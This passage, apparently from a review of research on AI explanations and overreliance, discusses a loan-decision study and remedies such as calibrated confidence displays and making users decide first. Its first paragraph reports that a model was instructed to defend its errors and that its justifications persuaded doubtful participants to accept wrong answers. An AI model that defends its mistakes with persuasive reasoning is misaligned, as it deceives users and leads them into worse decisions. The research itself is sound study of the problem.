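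The researchers found another pattern, more relevant to explanations, in nine people. These people paused for a long time over the ranking, typed a question to the model, and then accepted its wrong answer. They had doubts, but the model's justification persuaded them. Since the model was instructed to defend its errors, the study can't show how often this would happen with an ordinary model. It does show that being able to ask "why" offers little protection if the answer only has to be plausible.

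### Remedies for overreliance

Of the approaches covered here, telling users what an explanation can't show has the best evidence for improving understanding, especially when a second explanation fills the gap. Nobody has yet tested whether this guidance also improves decisions. It may not, because the people in the loan study who understood the model better still followed its mistakes.

The evidence for making people think first is mixed. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment in which limiting access to an AI's recommendations led people to consider its explanations more carefully and significantly reduced overreliance in food choices. Participants found this more demanding, and Liu and colleagues warn that such methods can also make people reject good advice. In the loan study, everyone decided alone first, and many still gave up right answers after seeing the advice. The study had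 no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so deciding first may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent this.

A system could instead ask the user to predict its answer. None of these experiments tried that, but a wrong prediction might make users more modest about their own understanding, as trying to explain a zip did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. Danry and colleagues also describe a system that turned the relevant information into questions for the user. These questions helped people spot logically flawed statements better than explanations from an AI that was always right.

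Showing uncertainty is useful only if the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. About 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right, but Liu and colleagues note that language models often fail this test. In the loan study, the model gave three wrong answers, two with high confidence and one with low confidence. It also had low confidence in at least two right answers. Displaying its confidence would have warned people about only one of the errors. (He and colleagues had picked the cases to include confident mistakes, so this share is not typical.) A high confidence figure can also persuade people. The four people who chose the salad after a real explanation all said they did so because the nutrition app was so certain, although the app was a mock-up that did no calculations.

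### When explanations improve decisions

Explanations sometimes lead to better decisions. Danry and colleagues cite research in which honest explanations helped people judge whether information was true, and other work in which they reduced overreliance. In their own experiment, accurate labels moved beliefs towards the truth with or without explanations. The discussions with an expert about image classifiers also helped, and in that study the explanations contained visible clues to which network was best.

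The participants in the loan study had no such clues, because they saw only the eleven details about each applicant that the AI saw. An explanation could show them what the AI had relied on, but not whether the applicant would repay. An applicant who reads an explanation of her own case is in a better position, because she can check a reported missed payment against her bank statement without understanding the model.
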